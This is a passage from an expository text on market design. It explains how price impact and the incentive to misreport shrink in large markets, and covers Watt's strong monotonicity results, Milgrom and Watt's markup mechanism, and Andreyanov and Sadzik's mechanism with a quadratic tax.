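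All this assumes that buyers care only about their own consumption. Trammell (2024), in *Ethical Consumerism*, studied consumers who also care about the total supply of each good, and showed that they generically prefer not to act even approximately as price takers. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that when the price rises by 1, each of N consumers buys one unit less and producers together supply N units more. If one consumer gives up a unit, the price falls by only about 1/(2N), but the other consumers together then buy about half a unit more. Total output therefore falls by only about half a unit, however large the market is.

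### Why replicas need the condition

Watt proved that, in replica economies, price impact is of order 1/N for every supply per copy if and only if the total demand of the base economy is strongly monotone. Sufficiency follows from the argument above, applied to total demand. The condition is necessary because, if it fails, demand hardly responds to some price change at certain prices, and one can choose the supply so that the market clears there. A flat stretch of demand does not affect the 1/N rate if the market clears far from it.

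The result extends to demand that responds more weakly to price. If the right side of the inequality is m‖p − p′‖^γ, with γ greater than 2, price impact is of order 1/N^(1/(γ−1)). This formula gives the same rates as before in the earlier examples where the density vanishes at the market-clearing price. When the density is proportional to the distance from that price, γ is 3 and the rate is 1/√N. When it is proportional to the ninth power of the distance, γ is 11 and the rate is 1/N^(1/10).

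No finite base economy with indivisible goods meets the condition, because its total demand stays constant except at certain prices. Such markets need a version of the condition for random buyers.

### The gap between neighbouring values

Watt illustrates this version with N buyers who each want one of M units, where M < N. The buyers' values are independent draws from the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. Each buyer's demand is a step function, but expected demand per buyer at price p is 1 − p, which is strongly monotone with m = 1.

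A buyer gets a unit only if she reports more than the M-th highest value among the other N − 1 buyers. The price then lies between that value and the (M − 1)-th highest, so she can gain at most the gap between these two values by lying. The N − 1 values divide the interval from 0 to 1 into N gaps. By symmetry, each gap has an average length of 1/N. With 100 buyers, the gap averages 0.01 and exceeds 0.03 only about 5 per cent of the time.

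The distribution need not be uniform. If its density is at least c everywhere on an interval, a gap of length g contains at least cg of the probability, so the average gap is at most 1/(cN).

The general theorem concerns buyers whose preferences are independent draws from a distribution with strongly monotone expected demand. For any ε > 0, the largest possible gain from lying is of order 1/N^(1−ε), with probability at least 1 minus a term of the same order. The exponent is slightly below 1 to allow for unlucky draws. In the uniform example, the chance that a particular gap is longer than 5/N is about 0.7 per cent in any large market, so a bound that holds with probability approaching 1 must shrink slightly more slowly than 1/N.

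To prove the theorem, Watt compares demand at two prices that are 1/N^(1−ε) apart. The expected difference in total demand is at least mN^ε units, which grows with the market. Bernstein's inequality, which limits chance deviations in sums of independent variables, implies that the actual difference is very likely to be at least half the expected one. Watt then uses a fine grid to extend this result from one pair of prices to all pairs.

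The constants in this proof are too loose for a designer to work out how many buyers are enough. With 10,000 buyers in the uniform example, the inequality gives 99 per cent confidence only for prices about 0.01 apart, which is a hundred times the average gap, and extending the result to all pairs loosens the bound further.

### Where the faster rate comes from

The theorem also implies that a buyer who knows only the distribution can expect to gain at most order 1/N^(1−ε) by misreporting. The general bound of Azevedo and Budish is of order 1/N^(1/2−ε). With 10,000 buyers, ignoring constants and the small ε, Watt's bound is 0.0001 and theirs is 0.01.

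The improvement comes from Watt's assumption of strongly monotone expected demand, under which a report may often change the price but almost never by much. Azevedo and Budish allow prices to jump. In their auction where the other bidders offer either $100 or $25, a bid that decides the price can change it by almost $75, and the expected gain from lying falls only at the 1/√N rate. Without an assumption like Watt's, a faster rate cannot be guaranteed even for a uniform-price auction.

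Watt's theorem covers only Walrasian mechanisms, whereas the bound for SP-L holds for every envy-free mechanism. But Watt allows infinitely many types, while the SP-L bound requires finitely many. With indivisible goods, the two results apply to different markets, because finitely many types make expected demand a step function, which cannot satisfy Watt's assumption of strong monotonicity.

The others' reports must also respond to prices, and honest preferences with this property do not guarantee that, as Thomson's bad equilibria show.

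### Two complementary goods

For indivisible goods, Watt gives a condition that is easier to check. Expected demand is strongly monotone if the probability that a random buyer demands different bundles at p and p′ is at least proportional to the distance between p and p′ (up to a maximum of 1). The probability is enough because any change in demand for an indivisible good is at least one whole unit.

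Watt applies this to two goods, x and y, that every buyer regards as complements. A buyer values x alone at a, y alone at b, and the pair at a + b + c, where a, b and c are positive. Suppose a and b are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and c is uniform between 0 and the largest number that keeps both a + c and b + c at or below 1. Let both prices be 0.50, and raise the price of x to 0.51. Among 10,000 buyers, about 114 give up x:

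| Buyers who switch | From | To | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who would buy y in any case | Both goods | Only y | 50 |
| Those who would not buy y in any case | Only x | Nothing | 25 |
| Those who want neither good by itself | Both goods | Nothing | 39 |

The buyers in the top two rows change only their demand for x, and when the price of y rises, equally many change only their demand for y. Demand therefore responds to price changes in every direction, and m is about 0.75 near these prices. Price impact still shrinks at a rate of nearly 1/N despite the complementarity.

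The example works only if supply is scarce enough to keep at least one of the prices well above zero. If both prices are 0.01, demand for x responds only about a twentieth as strongly to its price, because few buyers who already have y value x that little. As both prices approach zero, so does m.

### Markups when no prices clear the market

Market-clearing prices exist in this example because all buyers regard the goods as complements. They may not exist if buyers like Charlie and Sonia are in the same market, or if production has fixed costs. Milgrom and Watt designed their markup mechanism for such markets, which include wholesale electricity and fishing rights. Sellers receive prices p, buyers pay (1 + α)p, and everyone gets a bundle they like best at the prices they face. Production may exceed consumption, and the markup α pays for any excess.

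The simplest version tries different markups and does the following for each:

1. It divides every buyer's values by 1 + α. At prices p, a buyer with these lower values demands what the real buyer demands at (1 + α)p.
2. It smooths out indivisibilities and fixed costs, for example by letting a power plant run at half capacity for half its fixed cost.
3. It adds a fixed reserve to the demand for each good and computes market-clearing prices for the smoothed economy.
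4. It rounds any fractional assignments to bundles that the agents really like best at their prices. By the Shapley–Folkman theorem, the number of agents who need rounding is at most the number of goods, and the reserve covers any resulting shortage.
5. It checks whether buyers pay at least as much as sellers receive.

The mechanism uses the smallest markup that passes this check. Each trial only requires solving a convex optimisation problem, which is usually much easier than finding an exactly efficient allocation.

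Suppose a power plant can produce up to 100 units for a fixed cost of 2,000 and has no other costs. At a price of 20, its only profit-maximizing choices are to produce 100 units or shut down. There are plenty of identical plants, and each town demands 210 − 3P units at a price of P. With 11 towns, demand at a price of 20 is 1,650 units, which is not a multiple of 100. Below 20 no plant runs, and above 20 every plant does, so no price clears the market.

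With a reserve of 100 units, the mechanism runs 17 plants and charges buyers about 21.05. They buy 1,615 units, and the rest goes to waste. The table shows what happens as the number of towns increases:

| Towns | Markup | Unused units | Share of possible surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5.2% | 85 | 4.1% |
| 101 | 0.55% | 83 | 0.44% |
| 1,001 | 0.056% | 83 | 0.044% |

Milgrom and Watt proved that this pattern holds generally if individual indivisibilities stay bounded, prices stay within limits and the gains from trade grow in proportion to the market. The markup is then of order 1/N. The total welfare loss stays below a constant, so its share of the possible surplus is also of order 1/N.

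Their proof uses a new version of the first welfare theorem. For any feasible allocation and any prices p, the welfare loss is at most the value of unused goods at p plus what agents lose by not receiving their favourite bundles at p. Both terms are zero in a Walrasian equilibrium, so it is efficient, as the original theorem states. With 11 towns and a price of 20, the unused electricity is worth about 1,691 and buyers lose about 18 because the markup makes them buy less. The bound is 1,709, close to the actual loss of 1,671.

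Every markup mechanism is envy-free among buyers and among sellers, and is therefore SP-L when there are finitely many types. If expected demand and supply are strongly monotone, Milgrom and Watt show that an agent's ex post gain from misreporting shrinks at the faster rate of 1/N^(1−ε), with a probability of at least 1 minus a term of order 1/N. An agent can influence the markup as well as the prices, but influencing the markup adds little to the gain because the markup is only of order 1/N. The example does not satisfy strong monotonicity, which would require its plants to have different costs.

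The main drawback of the mechanism is wasted production. In the example with 11 towns, a markup of 7.6 per cent with 16 plants would waste nothing and be efficient, so the smallest markup is not always the best. Milgrom and Watt note that the full reserve is a theoretical guarantee and that a designer might manage with less. A designer could also keep the price at 20, run 16 plants and cut every town's purchases by 3 per cent, but buyers who expect such rationing have a reason to overstate their demand.

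Many electricity markets instead make "uplift" payments to producers whose revenue does not cover their fixed costs, which encourages them to exaggerate those costs. Milgrom and Watt cite a 2024 study by Ahunbay and co-authors that compared markup prices with uplift payments for European wholesale electricity markets. Markup prices were considerably faster to compute for relevant problem sizes and caused only a small welfare loss, while uplift payments led to substantial budget shortfalls. The study assumed honest reports, so it did not test incentives.

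### Exact honesty without a prior

In the Walrasian and markup mechanisms, traders may still gain slightly by lying. Andreyanov and Sadzik (2021), in *Robust Mechanism Design of Exchange*, designed a mechanism for one divisible good and money that removes this gain. Each trader does best by being honest if the others are honest, whatever the traders' types are. No trader ends up worse off than without trade, and the organiser never runs a deficit. The mechanism does not use any distribution of types.

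Its starting point is the efficient Groves mechanism, known in this setting as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which runs a deficit when people trade with one another. Andreyanov and Sadzik cover the deficit with a tax that grows with the square of the amount traded:

1. The mechanism finds a price p and trades qᵢ that sum to zero, such that each trader's marginal utility equals p + σqᵢ. Purchases count as positive and sales as negative. A buyer therefore stops buying while another unit is still worth more than p to her, and a seller stops selling while he would still accept less than p.
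2. It prices each unit separately. For the x-th unit, a buyer pays the price that would have resulted if she had reported a type that buys exactly x units. Sellers face the same rule in reverse.
3. It adds a tax of σqᵢ²/2.

Suppose four traders have types 8, 6, 4 and 2, and a trader of type t gains tq − q²/2 from trading a quantity q, before payments. The Walrasian price is 5, and the efficient trades are 3, 1, −1 and −3. With σ = 1/2, the price is still 5 but everyone trades a third less:

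| | Walrasian mechanism | VCG mechanism | With the quadratic tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the type-8 trader | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Her payment | 15 | 13.5 | 10 |
| The most she could gain by lying | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Organiser's balance | 0 | −3.33 | 0 |
| Total surplus | 10 | 10 | 8.89 |

Under Walrasian prices, the type-8 trader would do best to report 7.2 and buy only 2.4 units. With the tax, the mechanism already reduces her purchase as much as she would want, so she has no reason to lie.

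In larger markets of this kind, each trade is smaller than the efficient trade by a fraction 1/(N − 1), and the share of surplus lost is 1/(N − 1)². With 100 traders, trades are about 1 per cent too small and the loss is 0.01 per cent. In McAfee's double auction, which may exclude a pair of traders, the share lost is of order 1/N. When the good is divisible, the mechanism can reduce everyone's trade a little instead of excluding anyone.

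The mechanism needs no prior because Andreyanov and Sadzik restrict preferences directly. They assume that each extra unit lowers a trader's marginal utility by an amount between two positive limits. The upper limit ensures that demand responds to the price at a minimum rate, as in Watt's first theorem. When each trader's utility depends only on her own type, setting σ to this upper limit divided by N − 2 is enough to avoid a deficit. If the designer underestimates the limit, the mechanism may run a deficit, but honest reporting remains optimal.

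Andreyanov and Sadzik also allow the good's value to one trader to depend on what others know, as with financial assets. In one of their examples, half the traders care about one component of the asset's value and half about another. A high price in an ordinary double auction may then reflect good news for either group, so traders can't tell whether to buy or sell, and the market stays inefficient however large it gets. Their mechanism approaches efficiency if each trader's information has a vanishing average effect on the others' marginal utilities. The largest error in any trade is then of order 1/N + φ, where φ bounds that average effect.

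The direct mechanism requires the designer to know how utility depends on types. Andreyanov and Sadzik therefore also describe an auction that doesn't require this knowledge. In it, traders make their bids depend on the quantities that others trade. If values are private, traders need only submit an ordinary demand schedule. In a follow-up, *Optimal Robust Double Auctions* (2022), Andreyanov, Park and Sadzik look for the mechanism with the highest revenue when values are private.

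No mechanism with the same guarantees can do better in the worst case. For every N above 2, some economies that satisfy the assumptions force any such mechanism to misallocate at least one trader's quantity by order 1/N + φ. With private values, a trader can change the price by order 1/N, and she will be honest only if the mechanism gives her a discount of about that size on her units. Without outside money, the mechanism has to recover these discounts by keeping marginal utilities about 1/N away from the price, which makes trades too small or too large by a similar amount.

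Tierney instead required full efficiency and asked how often somebody can gain by lying. The setting is again one divisible good and money, and everyone must find the trades acceptable. On a large class of quasilinear economies, every efficient rule can be manipulated at economies arbitrarily close to any given one. This result concerns how common such opportunities are, but each may be worth very little in a large market with responsive demand.
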